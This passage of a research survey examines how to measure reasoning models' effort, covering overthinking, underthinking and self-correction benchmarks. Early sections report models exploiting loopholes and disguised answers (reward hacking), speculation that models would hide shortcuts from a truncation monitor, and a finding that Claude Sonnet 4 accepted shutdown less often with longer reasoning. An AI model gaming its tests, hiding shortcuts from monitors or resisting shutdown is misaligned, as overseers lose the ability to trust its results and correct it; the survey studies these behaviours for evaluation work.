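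To flag individual responses, they compared each response's area with the average for the same model before training. They scored the flags with F1, which combines the share of flags that are right with the share of cases caught, and is 1 for a perfect detector. On mathematics problems with and without the disguised answer, truncation scored nearly 1.0, and a much larger model that read the reasoning for signs of cheating scored about 0.7. On programming problems, truncation scored 0.6 and the larger model scored less than 0.1.

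Wang and colleagues identified which responses used the disguised answer by replacing it with a wrong one and checking whether the model then failed. This check resembles Harding and Sharadin's test for trying, and it shows what the output was directed at. The truncation score measures progress. It shows only that the answer was available early, which can have innocent causes.

Ordinary reasoning models often reach the answer early. In *DyCon* (2026), the correct answer first appeared at a median of 33 percent of the way through the reasoning for one model and 43 percent for another. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) uses the same kind of cuts to measure needless reasoning, which the next section discusses. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) uses the shortest sufficient stretch of reasoning to measure how difficult a problem is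 for the model. An early rise in the curve can therefore mean that the model cheated, that it kept reasoning after it had finished, or that the problem was easy for it. Wang and colleagues suggest running the trained model and its earlier version on questions without loopholes to see how much of the rise comes from a general habit of reasoning too long.

The test fails on some tasks. On multiple-choice questions a model can guess from the options, so its answer may not depend on its reasoning even when there is no loophole. One small model that learned a programming loophole stopped writing any reasoning, so there was none to cut. Some shortcuts also take a lot of work, as GPT-5.6 Sol's searches for existing fixes on SWE-Bench Pro apparently did, and this violates the method's main assumption. Wang and colleagues also expect that if developers penalised early answers in training, models would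 learn to make their shortcuts visible only at the end.

To run the test, an evaluator needs to see the model's full reasoning and make the model continue from an edited version of it. Many closed models allow neither. The test doesn't require access to the network's internal numbers.

### The structure of the reasoning

The last approach examines how the steps in the text fit together. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models*, gave models grid puzzles such as Tents, where the solver places tents next to trees. One language model splits the written reasoning into single claims, such as "row 3, column 4 is a tent", and another links each claim to the earlier claims it follows from. This produces a graph with an arrow from each premise to its conclusion. A program checks most of the claims against the puzzle's true solution.

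Their flow-efficiency score measures how far the reasoning concentrates on a few claims. Imagine pouring a unit of water into the graph, divided equally among the claims that have no premises. At each claim, the water divides equally among the conclusions drawn from it, and it drains away where there are none. Let $m(v)$ be the share of all the flow that passes through claim $v$, and let $H = -\sum_v m(v)\log m(v)$ be the entropy of those shares. Then

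$$\eta = \frac{\log |V| - H}{\log |V| - \log |C^*|},$$

where $|V|$ is the number of claims in the graph and $|C^*|$ is the smallest number that states the solution. With 100 claims and a solution of 10, $\eta$ is 0 if the flow spreads evenly over all 100 and 1 if it spreads evenly over only 10.

In 85 solved Tents runs by three open models, the correlation between this score and token count was −0.05, indistinguishable from zero, but the correlation varied by model. It was about −0.40 for both DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3 235B, whose longer responses had lower scores, and 0.18 for Kimi K2. The score correlated with the share of claims that were correct (0.33) and the share that contributed to the solution (0.55). Longer responses contained more checking relative to the reasoning that produced the solution.

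Berdoz and colleagues also compared 10 failed runs with 35 successful ones on puzzles of the same sizes. The failed runs scored less than half as high, their graphs were about 50 percent larger, and their first mistakes came earlier. The sample is small, but the result fits the earlier evidence that models often write more when they fail.

The score measures how directly the reasoning leads to the solution, which is closer to progress than to effort. It can fall when effort rises, because a model that explores several possibilities or rechecks its answer adds claims that draw flow away from the solution. The score is therefore a poor measure of how hard a model tried, although the size of the graph gives a rough count of the steps the model wrote down.

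The method needs only the full text of the reasoning, but turning text into a graph introduces errors. When the researchers checked 200 links by hand, 75.5 percent were fully correct, and most of the faulty ones lacked a premise. Each type of puzzle also needs its own list of possible claims and rules. Scores from different set-ups are not comparable, because they depend on what the graph includes. For the same three models, the score averaged above 0.8 when the graph included the solution's final statement and about 0.15 when it didn't.

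A graph of claims could still help an evaluator test whether a model is trying. If she changes one clue in the puzzle, the claims that depend on that clue should change and the others should mostly stay the same. If the claims stay the same no matter what the clues are, the text was probably not directed at solving the puzzle.

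## Judging whether a model thought too much or too little

A model overthinks when it reasons more than a problem needs, which wastes tokens or lowers accuracy. It underthinks when it answers, or drops a promising line of thought, before reasoning enough. Judging either one requires comparing how much the model reasoned with how much the problem needed, and existing measures differ mainly in how they estimate that need.

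### Reasoning after the first correct answer

An early measure of overthinking comes from a team at Tencent. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*, asked several models for the sum of 2 and 3. (This Chen and the Wang below are not the ones whose measures appeared earlier.) QwQ-32B-Preview, one of the first open reasoning models, wrote 901 tokens containing 13 separate solutions. The first solution gave the right answer after 39 tokens, so the response had an outcome efficiency of 39/901, or 4.3 percent. Over $N$ problems, the measure is

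$$\text{outcome efficiency} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} \frac{c_i f_i}{n_i},$$

where $n_i$ is the length of response $i$ in tokens, $f_i$ is the number of tokens up to the first correct answer, and $c_i$ is 1 if the response contains a correct answer anywhere and 0 if it doesn't.

On three sets of mathematics problems, QwQ and DeepSeek-R1 scored between 42 and 52 percent. In more than 92 percent of responses that contained a correct answer, the first solution was already correct. Both models wrote more solutions for easier problems. QwQ averaged 3.7 solutions on the easiest levels of one test and 3.0 on the hardest, although it used more tokens in total as difficulty rose.

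A low score can come from wrong answers as well as from waste, because a wrong response counts as zero. Llama-3.3-70B writes one solution and stops, so its score of 75.4 percent on the hardest set is just the share of problems it got right. A score of 50 percent could come from a model that writes twice as much as it needs, or from one that stops promptly and fails half the problems.

The measure also counts every check of a correct answer as waste, though the check happens before the answer is known to be correct. Chen and colleagues tested the value of these checks by training QwQ on shortened versions of its own responses. On the hardest set, the original model averaged 2,408 tokens and 93.0 percent accuracy. Training on responses that ended at the first correct solution cut this to 1,016 tokens and 91.0 percent. Training on responses that kept one further correct solution gave 1,331 tokens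 and 92.8 percent. Most of the benefit of checking therefore seems to come from the first check, although the two trained models differ by only nine problems out of 500.

A model may be able to answer correctly before its reasoning states the answer. To account for this, *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* cuts the reasoning off at different points, samples 16 answers from each cut, and finds the earliest cut with the highest accuracy. The overthinking ratio is the share of tokens after that cut, and the accuracy degradation is how far accuracy has fallen by the end. If 25 percent of answers are correct after 1,000 tokens, 75 percent after 2,000 and 50 percent after all 5,000, the ratio is 60 percent and the degradation is 25 percentage points.

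Across six open models and 963 questions, the average ratio was 64.3 percent and the average degradation was 9.03 points. Both figures are probably too high. With only 16 answers per cut, some cut will look best by luck, and the degradation can never be negative because the best cut is at least as accurate as the last one. When the researchers used only four of the 16 answers, the ratio rose to 74.7 percent and the degradation to 11.1 points, so using more than 16 would presumably lower both. A question the model never gets right also counts as 100 percent overthinking, because its best accuracy, zero, is reached before any reasoning.

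In the same data, accuracy was 36 percent with no reasoning and 72 percent with all of it. Choosing the best token cap for each question with hindsight would have raised it to about 76 percent, and choosing the best stopping point for each attempt to about 81 percent. More than half of the possible gain over 72 percent therefore depends on knowing the best stopping point for a particular attempt, which no evaluator knows beforehand. The ratio also differed by 20 points on average between two attempts by the same model at the same question, so one response is weak evidence that a model overthinks.

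### Reasoning after an abandoned idea

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*, look at wrong answers instead. In their main example, QwQ received a problem with two equations and saw within 411 tokens that they resembled ellipses. That idea could have led to the answer, but the model dropped it, went through 24 more thoughts and ended with a guess after 7,681 tokens. The underthinking score for this response is the share of its tokens that came after the idea, (7,681 − 411)/7,681, or about 0.95. For a set of $N$ wrong responses it is

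$$\text{underthinking score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} \frac{n_i - g_i}{n_i},$$

where $n_i$ is again the length of the response and $g_i$ is the number of tokens up to the end of the first thought that could have led to the right answer. If there is no such thought, the response scores zero, because the model had no good idea to abandon. This is how Wang and colleagues try to separate underthinking from a lack of understanding.

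The separation depends on recognising a good idea. Two other models were given the correct answer and judged whether each thought could lead to it. They found at least one thought that could in more than 70 percent of wrong responses. But in a check on 90 thoughts, they wrongly approved about 18 percent of the bad ones. If their errors are independent, a response with ten bad thoughts has an 87 percent chance of containing at least one that they approve, so the true share of wrong responses with an abandoned good idea could be much lower than 70 percent.

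On average, the reasoning models used 225 percent more tokens in wrong responses than in right ones and switched thoughts 418 percent more often. To test whether the switching itself does harm, Wang and colleagues discouraged it by subtracting 3 from the model's scores for words such as "alternatively" during the first 600 tokens of a thought. This cuts the odds of writing such a word by a factor of about 20 but doesn't rule it out.

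| Model and test | Accuracy, normal | Accuracy, with penalty | Switching words per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ, hardest MATH500 problems | 83.1 | 83.7 | 12.6 → 5.7 |
| QwQ, GPQA Diamond | 57.6 | 59.1 | 21.1 → 7.3 |
| QwQ, AIME 2024 | 38.3 | 44.1 | 16.1 → 13.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, AIME 2024 | 61.4 | 64.1 | 8.2 → 4.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1, AIME 2024 | 73.8 | 74.8 | 13.8 → 5.7 |

Accuracy rose in every row, which is better evidence than the correlation. But the largest gain came where switching fell least. DeepSeek-R1 used less than half as many switching words and gained one point in accuracy, so most of its switches were probably not preventing correct answers. *SmartSwitch* (2025), a later study of the same problem, similarly counts only hasty switching as underthinking, because a model has good reason to leave an idea that doesn't work.

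### Testing for both faults

*OptimalThinkingBench* (Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tests for both overthinking and underthinking, because a model could avoid the first by always answering at once or the second by always reasoning at length. The overthinking test has 1,460 easy questions, such as the length in centimetres of a one-metre steel rod. For most of them, the researchers kept a question only if a model answered it correctly in all eight attempts. The underthinking test has 610 harder questions, mainly from reasoning tasks on which a small model that reasons had beaten a much larger one that doesn't by at least ten points.

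On the easy half, a correct answer earns $1 - n/1000$ points after $n$ tokens of thinking, and nothing after 1,000. On the hard half, only accuracy counts. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the two,

$$F_1 = \frac{2ab}{a+b},$$

which stays close to the lower one. For OpenAI's o3, with 78.6 on the easy half and 65.0 on the hard half, it is 71.1. That was the highest score among the 33 models in the October 2025 version, which predates the current generation.

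| Model | Thinking tokens, easy half | Score, easy half | Accuracy, hard half | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 235 | 78.6 | 65.0 | 71.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 154 | 83.3 | 57.9 | 68.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, thinking | 706 | 71.3 | 58.3 | 64.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, not thinking | 0 | 97.4 | 32.1 | 48.3 |
| Qwen3-235B, not thinking | 0 | 96.7 | 18.9 | 31.7 |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 1,632 | 14.6 | 55.5 | 23.2 |

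The overall score depends heavily on the 1,000-token limit. Qwen3-235B scored lower with thinking than without it, even though thinking nearly tripled its accuracy on hard problems. With a limit of 5,000 tokens, it would score higher with thinking. The benchmark also counts only the tokens that a model marks as thinking, so it leaves out any working that the model writes into its answer.

A low score on the hard half doesn't necessarily mean that a model thought too little, either. Qwen3-1.7B, the small model used to help select the tasks, averaged 13,072 tokens per hard question and got 29.2 percent right, so it more likely lacked the ability.

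The benchmark is more informative about what triggers long reasoning. When Aggarwal and colleagues added irrelevant options to multiple-choice questions, models wrote about 42 more tokens for each one added. Models also reasoned longer on questions with numerical answers, even when the number was a simple fact. Adding "don't overthink" to the prompt cut the Qwen3 models' thinking on the easy half by 23 percent without lowering accuracy there. Methods that train models to reason more briefly did worse, lowering accuracy on the hard half in five of six cases.

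### How hard questions make length look harmful

Many claims about overthinking start from the fact that long responses are more often wrong. That can be true of a model that benefits from longer reasoning on every question. Suppose a test has equal numbers of easy and hard questions, and a model makes a normal attempt and a longer attempt at each:

| | Normal attempt | Longer attempt |
|---|---|---|
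| Easy question | 200 tokens, 90% right | 400 tokens, 92% right |
| Hard question | 2,000 tokens, 30% right | 4,000 tokens, 45% right |

Doubling the length of a response raises accuracy by 2 points on easy questions and 15 on hard ones. But if an evaluator pools the results, responses of up to 400 tokens are right 91 percent of the time and those of 2,000 or more only 37.5 percent. Length appears to lower accuracy by more than 50 points because the hard questions get the long responses.

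The same thing happens when an evaluator compares the lengths of right and wrong answers. In the normal attempts at 100 questions of each kind, the 120 right answers average 650 tokens and the 80 wrong ones average 1,775. The wrong answers are 173 percent longer, even though every attempt at a given kind of question had the same length, so length did not affect whether any of them was right. The 225 percent that Wang and colleagues report also compares answers to different problems. Their models wrote more and switched more often on harder problems, so some of that gap, and of the gap in switching, must come from difficulty. The test of the switching penalty avoids this problem because it compares results on the same questions with and without the penalty.

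Sampling the same question many times is one way to remove the effect of difficulty. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) sorts each question's samples by length, then averages accuracy across questions for the shortest samples, the second shortest, and so on. Every question counts equally in each average, so the averages for longer samples don't come mostly from hard questions. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) instead rescales lengths so that the shortest attempt at each problem is 0 and the longest is 1. For Qwen3 and gpt-oss on AIME problems, accuracy rose with relative length to a peak, then fell.

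This shows that the longest attempts at a problem tend to do worse, but not that their length is the cause. As with the long failures on ARC, the model may have gone wrong and kept searching. To test whether length does harm, an evaluator has to control it by requesting a budget, changing the effort setting or cutting the reasoning short, and then compare accuracy on the same questions. She also has to check that the actual lengths changed.

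### Tasks on which longer reasoning lowers accuracy

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, used both approaches. In one condition they asked models for different amounts of reasoning. In the other they set no budget, took five responses to each question and ranked them by length. Accuracy stayed high with long reasoning on standard arithmetic tests, so they built or chose tasks that might mislead a model, and found five kinds of failure:

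- **Distraction.** A question mentions an apple and an orange, adds irrelevant statistics or computer code, and asks how many fruits there are. With longer reasoning, Claude models increasingly tried to use the irrelevant material.
- **Familiar framing.** A question resembles the birthday paradox but only asks how many rooms it mentions. OpenAI's o3 resisted ordinary distractors but tried to solve the famous problem. It did better when extra distractors made the paradox harder to recognise.
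- **Spurious correlation.** Models predict students' grades from their habits. Hours of study correlate with the real grades at 0.73, but with longer reasoning Claude Opus 4 gave more weight to sleep and stress. Showing it other students' habits and grades largely corrected this.
- **Loss of focus.** In logic puzzles with many interlocking clues, the shortest responses worked through the clues systematically, while the longest often tested every possibility and second-guessed sound deductions.
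- **Changes in stated attitudes.** With longer reasoning, the share of Claude Sonnet 4's answers that accepted being switched off fell from 60 to 47 percent. For o3, the share rose slightly, from 72 to 76 percent.

The last of these is a change in what a model expresses, and has no correct answer to measure effort against.

Claude Opus 4's results on the counting questions are the best evidence that longer reasoning harms accuracy. Its accuracy fell from nearly 100 percent to between 85 and 90 percent both when Gema and colleagues requested more reasoning and when they compared responses to the same question that naturally varied in length. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell much further, from 70 to 30 percent with five distractors, but only in the second comparison. Its longest responses may have been long because the distractors had already misled it.

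The logic puzzles raise the same doubt. All three main models did worse when their natural responses were longer. When the researchers requested more reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 still did worse, but Opus 4 improved, declined and recovered, and o3 showed no clear trend. Gema and colleagues suggest that models explore less systematically without a budget. It is at least as likely that the natural responses were long because the models got stuck. The requested budgets were also a fairly weak manipulation, since they correlated only modestly with how much the models wrote.

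*The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) shows how easily difficulty and length can be confused. The study gave models puzzles that required rearranging items through an exact series of moves. GPT-4o solved 78 percent of puzzles that needed 10 moves and 34 percent of those that needed 30. Guo and colleagues conclude that extended reasoning causes the failures. But a constant 2.5 percent chance of a slip on each move would already give 78 percent after 10 moves and 47 percent after 30, so much of the fall could come from longer puzzles having more places to go wrong. When the researchers encouraged longer reasoning on these puzzles, accuracy rose by 0.8 points, which suggests that the extra reasoning barely helped but did no harm.

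Newer models have mostly done better at higher effort on tests that aren't designed to mislead them. *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 solved 81 times as many of its 300 logic puzzles at extra-high effort as with no reasoning, apparently 81 puzzles compared with one, even though 35 percent of the extra-high requests failed before the model returned anything. In *From Pixels to BFS* (2026), a maze test, GPT-5.5 solved 15 mazes with no reasoning, 92 at low effort and 96 at medium. A Claude Sonnet model fell from 6 mazes with no reasoning to 2 at low effort, but these numbers are so small that the difference may be chance. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design, cites figures from DeepSeek in which raising V4.1-Flash's effort from 25 to 100 lifted its average on eight benchmarks from 67.1 to 76.3 percent, using about two and a half times as many tokens.

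In these results, performance keeps improving at higher effort, but by less. We can't tell from them whether the 2025 failures persist, because an average over ordinary problems can rise while accuracy falls on misleading ones. Running the counting questions on a current model at every effort level would be an easy way to find out.

### Too much effort or badly placed effort

A model that gives thirteen solutions to 2 + 3 seems to have thought too much, because it already had the answer and neither counting objects nor converting the numbers to binary could improve it. On harder problems, the later reasoning is often a check, and a model that can't tell whether its answer is right has good reason to check it. Whether it thought too much then depends on whether it had the information it needed to stop. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, a survey by Hu, Gu and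 colleagues (2026), describes evidence that models' internal states carry information about whether an answer is correct, but that models don't reliably use it to end their reasoning. If so, much overthinking is a failure to decide when to stop, and making the model work less in general would remove useful checks along with useless ones.

In the distractor tasks, a model that applies the mathematics of the birthday paradox to a question about the number of rooms may be working hard on the wrong problem. An evaluator can detect this with Harding and Sharadin's test, by changing the irrelevant statistics and keeping the rooms the same. If the answer changes, the model's output wasn't directed at counting rooms, and the extra tokens shouldn't count as effort on that task. Agents can also misplace effort by planning when they should act, which a later section covers.

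The responses that Wang and colleagues describe as underthinking are long. A model that writes 7,270 tokens after dropping a good idea more likely failed to recognise the idea as good, or couldn't see how to finish it, than was trying to save work. When they told DeepSeek-R1 to complete every idea and not give up halfway, its accuracy fell from 73.8 to 72.4 percent. The same prompt also told the model to keep its responses brief, so the result is only weak evidence that willingness wasn't the problem.

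Short wrong answers are a better place to look for low effort. Aggarwal and colleagues found that some models without a thinking stage wrote that they were searching a maze systematically, but took the first plausible path and never checked it. If such a model succeeds when it carries out the search, the first failure came from too little effort. A later section covers a disputed case in which reasoning models wrote less as puzzles got harder.

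When a model fails after a long response, an evaluator can test whether it gave up on an idea it could have finished. She cuts the response just after the abandoned idea, has the same model continue from there several times with a penalty for switching ideas, and compares the results with fresh attempts under the same penalty. If the continuations succeed much more often, the model could have finished the idea and underthought the problem. If they still fail, the idea may have looked promising only to a judge who already knew the answer.

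## Testing whether a model corrects itself

Researchers test self-correction by measuring whether a model's answers improve after it checks them. Checking an answer before stopping looks like a sign of trying, as it does when a student finishes an exam early and goes back over her answers. But checking only helps if it corrects wrong answers and leaves right ones alone, and a model can write that it is double-checking without doing either.

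A model may correct a wrong answer spontaneously, after feedback, or after a nudge. In spontaneous correction, it finds the mistake unprompted while still working. Feedback is a message that the answer is wrong, and a nudge is a prompt to continue or look again that doesn't reveal whether the answer is right. Only feedback gives the model new information, so corrections after feedback and after a nudge support different conclusions about effort.

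### Early models and requests to review

By 2023, several papers had reported that language models could improve their reasoning by reviewing it. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) found that some of these gains depended on experimenters checking each answer against an answer key and stopping the process once the model was right. Huang and colleagues repeated this procedure, then ran it without the key, so that the model had to review every answer and decide whether to change it. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge (CommonSenseQA).

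| Model and test | First answer | After two reviews, no key | With the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 80.0 | 85.5 |

When the answer key is used to retry only wrong answers, the score cannot fall. Some of the gain may also come from ruling out options already tried. CommonSenseQA questions have five options, so a model that picked an untried option at random in each round would correct half of its wrong answers, on average, in two rounds. For GPT-3.5, that would be a gain of 12.1 points, and the actual gain was 13.9.

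When the models reviewed their answers without access to the answer key, their accuracy fell in every case reported. GPT-3.5 kept its first answer on about three quarters of the GSM8K problems, and when it changed an answer, it was more likely to change a right one to a wrong one than the reverse. Huang and colleagues conclude that the models could not judge whether their own reasoning was correct.

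A drop in accuracy doesn't show that a model can't find its mistakes, though. If a share $a$ of the first answers are right, and a review repairs a share $r$ of the wrong ones and spoils a share $d$ of the right ones, accuracy changes by

$$(1-a)\,r - a\,d.$$

Before trying to correct itself, GPT-4 scored 95.5 percent on GSM8K, or about 21 right answers for every wrong one. To keep that score, it would have had to fix a share of its wrong answers about 21 times as large as the share of right answers it spoiled. A strong model can therefore lose accuracy even if it fixes many of its mistakes.

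Huang and colleagues also found that some review requests explained the task more fully than the original prompt did. In a writing task with constraints, this extra information produced the earlier gain from reviewing. When they moved those instructions into the original prompt, the first answers scored 81.8 and reviewing lowered the score to 75.1.

### Budget forcing

Reasoning models often check their work, so they might make better use of a nudge. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, tested this with budget forcing, their method for controlling the length of a model's reasoning from outside. They first trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 difficult questions with reasoning written by a Gemini model. To shorten the new model's reasoning, the software inserts the marker that ends it, and the model has to answer. To lengthen the reasoning, the software blocks that marker when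 the model would otherwise stop and adds "Wait", and the model continues from there.

In an example from "s1: Simple test-time scaling", the model counts the letter r in "raspberry", gets 2 and is about to stop. After "Wait" is added to its reasoning, it rereads the question, counts again and gets 3.

Across whole tests, the gains were small. Accuracy rose from 50.0 to 56.7 percent on AIME 2024, from 56.6 to 59.6 on GPQA Diamond and from 92.6 to 93.0 on MATH500. Those gains amount to two questions out of 30, six out of 198 and two out of 500. The gain on AIME had levelled off by the sixth "Wait", and blocking the end of the reasoning too often could send the model into repetitive loops. An important strength of the experiment is that the software added "Wait" whether or not the answer was right, so the scores reflect any right answers that the added word made wrong.

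*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) leaves open whether budget forcing would work better on models trained by reinforcement learning, since s1 had learned only from worked examples. In *Budget Internalization* (2026), Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues tried it on a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, after reinforcement learning that cut off every attempt at about 4,000 tokens. With the same limit, the trained model scored 35 points higher than the original on AIME problems. With a 64,000-token limit, it scored 30 points lower because it still stopped after about 5,000 tokens on average, while the original went on for about 27,000 and kept improving.

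The trained model stopped with more than 90 percent of its budget left, which might suggest low effort. Zavidnyi and colleagues tested whether early stopping was the whole problem by deleting the model's final answer and adding "Wait", up to four times. With the 64,000-token limit, accuracy didn't change on AIME and rose by 2.7 points on GPQA and 5.0 on a programming test. They conclude that the training had compressed the reasoning itself rather than only teaching the model to stop early. That is probably right, but adding "Wait" produced only about 2,700 more tokens, which still left the model far short of the original's usual length. The experiment shows that "Wait" could not restore the lost performance, but not whether another way of making the model reason for longer would.

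Forcing an early answer had a much larger effect. With a limit of about 4,000 tokens, the original model scored low mostly because it ran out of tokens before answering on 96 percent of GPQA questions. When the software made it answer at that point, accuracy rose by 56 points. Guessing among four options would account for about 24 of those points, so the model had often already done enough reasoning to answer correctly.

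### Errors in a model's own text

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tests whether a model that fails to correct an error lacks the ability or has it but doesn't use it. The test presents the same error in two places. In one condition, the user asks for 1 + 1, and the experimenter writes the wrong answer, 3, into the model's own response and lets the model continue. In the other, the user's message contains both the question and the wrong answer. If a model corrects the error in the user's message but not in its own response, it must have been able to recognise the error.

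The tests were 286 trivial questions, 1,313 school mathematics problems with planted mistakes, and 448 harder problems with mistakes that language models had actually made. The table shows the average percentage of correct final answers for 14 open models without a reasoning stage.

| Test | Error in the model's answer | Same error in the user's message | Error in the model's answer, then "Wait" |
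|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 49.9 | 91.0 | 95.7 |
| School mathematics | 18.3 | 88.1 | 79.6 |
| Harder mathematics | 20.0 | 62.0 | 50.4 |

Tsui's measure, the blind spot, is the share of this ability that disappears when the error is in the model's own text:

$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy after the model's error}}{\text{accuracy after the user's error}}.$$

For the school mathematics averages, this is 1 − 18.3/88.1, or 79 percent. The average over all models and tests was 64.5 percent, and adding "Wait" reduced it by 89.3 percent.

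Reasoning models had little or no blind spot. Adding "Wait" brought several ordinary models close to their reasoning counterparts. DeepSeek-V3 rose from 56.7 to 90.2 percent, and DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model built on it, scored 90.8. Tsui attributes the difference largely to training data. In several common training sets for ordinary models, a typical example contains no words such as "wait" or "hold on", while in two large sets of reasoning text it contains between 30 and 170. Training a small Llama model on 5,306 reasoning examples cut its blind spot by 76 percent. The survey by Hu and colleagues reports that models already have internal representations of backtracking before they are trained to reason. Both results suggest that reasoning training partly teaches a model to use an ability it already has.

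One limit of the benchmark as a test of effort is that every answer in it is wrong, so changing the answer is never a mistake. Half of the trivial questions ask which of two numbers is larger or smaller, and a model that switched whenever it read "Wait" would get all of those right. Results on the mathematics problems are better evidence of unused ability, because the model has to work out the correct number rather than just switch answers.

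The second limit is that most of the errors were planted, and a model may easily fix a mistake it would never have made. Tsui also showed small models their own real errors as if a user had made them, and the models corrected only 4.3 to 10.8 percent. Tsui treats this as a minimum for the share of its own errors that a model could have caught. Even that may be too high, because a fresh attempt at the same problems would presumably get some of them right without any checking. The large blind spot therefore doesn't mean that most ordinary failures come from a lack of effort.

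### Whether checking changes the answer

Reasoning models check their work without being asked, but the checks seldom change the answer. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) studied eight reasoning models on five mathematics tests, with 3,427 responses from each model. Another model marked every place in the reasoning where a candidate answer appeared, and Kang and colleagues compared each candidate with the one before.

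More than 90 percent of the later candidate answers repeated the previous one. For most models, fewer than 2 percent of later candidates replaced a wrong answer with a right one. The reasoning after the first candidate used 16.8 to 47.8 percent of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. Models did more of this checking on easy problems than on hard ones.

The 2 percent figure makes checking look less useful than it is. If a model corrects its first answer and then confirms the new one nine times, only one of its ten checks counts as a correction. Most first answers are also right, at least on the easier tests, so most checks have nothing to correct. A better measure is the share of wrong first answers that end up right. If a model's first answers are 80 percent right and its final answers 83 percent, it has corrected at least 3 of every 20 wrong ones. The 2 percent figure also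 leaves out mistakes the model fixes before it states a candidate answer, and these may make up much of the useful correction.

*Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) reports that when a reasoning model's first step leads to a wrong answer, the final answer is usually wrong too, and describes the models' reputation for self-correction as overstated. Difficulty could explain part of this, because a hard problem makes both the first step and the final answer more likely to be wrong. The paper also found that models wrote about as much after a first step that was already enough to reach the right answer as they did after a wrong one, so the amount of further writing was a poor sign that the model had found something to fix.

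Kang and colleagues also found that checking can help in training even if it rarely changes an answer. They trained two ordinary models on solutions cut off at different points, from the first candidate answer to the sixth, and kept the total number of training tokens equal. The models trained on the longest solutions scored about 4 points higher than those trained on the shortest. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of the gain, and later corrections for 0.3. A model that has learned from many checks may therefore need fewer corrections, so a low correction rate doesn't necessarily mean the model is careless.

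### Repeated submissions with and without feedback

In the AISI study discussed earlier for its budget sweep, McFadyen and colleagues also compared nudges with feedback. After each submission, they asked the model to consider whether its approach was likely to be right, then refine the answer or try something substantially different. Without feedback, this message was only a nudge. With feedback, the run ended at the first fully correct answer. The table shows how many percentage points later submissions added to the first submission's success rate.

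| Benchmark | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.3 | 25.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 12.7 | 16.0 |
| HealthBench | 12.7 | 15.7 |
| TerminalBench | 8.4 | 12.4 |
| FrontierMath | 5.3 | 7.5 |

Feedback made a statistically significant difference to eventual success on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro but not on the other three benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, models needed 12 or 13 submissions to reach 90 percent of the gain. The researchers had removed the multiple-choice questions, so models could not work through a list of options, but each rejection still ruled out an answer and showed that the model should keep searching. This information may explain the entire extra gain from feedback, in which case the gain doesn't show that models held anything back on their first submission.

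Even with feedback, most failed runs ended before the budget ran out. About half of the runs on Humanity's Last Exam never produced an accepted answer, and more than 90 percent of those ended because the model kept submitting equivalent answers after being told they were wrong. That looks like giving up, although the model may have had no other idea. Some of its rejected answers may also have been right, because the automatic grader rejected 12 percent of the correct answers in a sample that McFadyen and colleagues checked.

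The gains without feedback are hard to interpret because any right submission counts, even one that the model later replaces. The figures therefore include wrong answers that the model fixed but ignore right answers that it replaced with wrong ones. When McFadyen and colleagues scored only one submission per run, either the first or the last, success rates fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then abandoned it. HealthBench's grading is also noisy, which inflates the best of several scores, so the 12.7-point gain there is weak evidence that the models could correct themselves.

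SWE-Bench Pro is a better case because models that reached a working repair generally kept it, so the gain of 12.7 points without feedback is close to a true improvement. But these models could run the software between submissions, and a failed test is outside information even if the grader reveals nothing, so the gain doesn't show that they could have found their mistakes just by rereading their work. It does show that they could have done more with the tools they already had, which is evidence of low effort on the first submission.

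### Nudging right answers too

If a model stops on its own with budget left, then improves its answer when asked to reconsider without being given any new information, it had the ability and opportunity to do better but didn't use them. This is some of the most direct evidence of low effort an evaluator can get, but only if she asks the model to reconsider right answers as well as wrong ones.

Suppose a model gets 60 questions right on a test of 100 questions with two options each, and adding "Wait" after an answer always makes it switch. Adding "Wait" after only the 40 wrong answers raises its score to 100, so it appears able to answer every question correctly. Adding it after all 100 answers lowers the score to 40. Models may switch like this because a request to look again can suggest that something is wrong. *Are You Sure?* (2023) found that challenging models' answers lowered their performance,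 and Huang and colleagues found the same when they asked models to review their answers.

Suppose the nudge repairs 12 of the 40 wrong answers and spoils 3 of the 60 right ones. The score rises by 9 points, and the model can't have achieved this gain by learning which answers were wrong. The evaluator should report repaired and spoiled answers separately, because 30 repairs and 21 spoiled answers would also raise the score by 9 points, but would suggest that the model changes its answers too easily.

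The evaluator also needs to compare the nudge with fresh attempts that use about as many tokens in total. Some wrong answers are chance slips, and a model that starts again will avoid some of them without checking anything. Huang and colleagues made a similar comparison for a method in which several copies of a model debate their answers. With nine responses per problem, the debate scored 83.0 percent on GSM8K, while a simple vote among independent answers scored 88.2 percent. If fresh attempts do as well as the nudge, the model could still have done better than its first answer, but the evaluator has no evidence that it can find its own mistakes.

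## Reading how an agent's run ended

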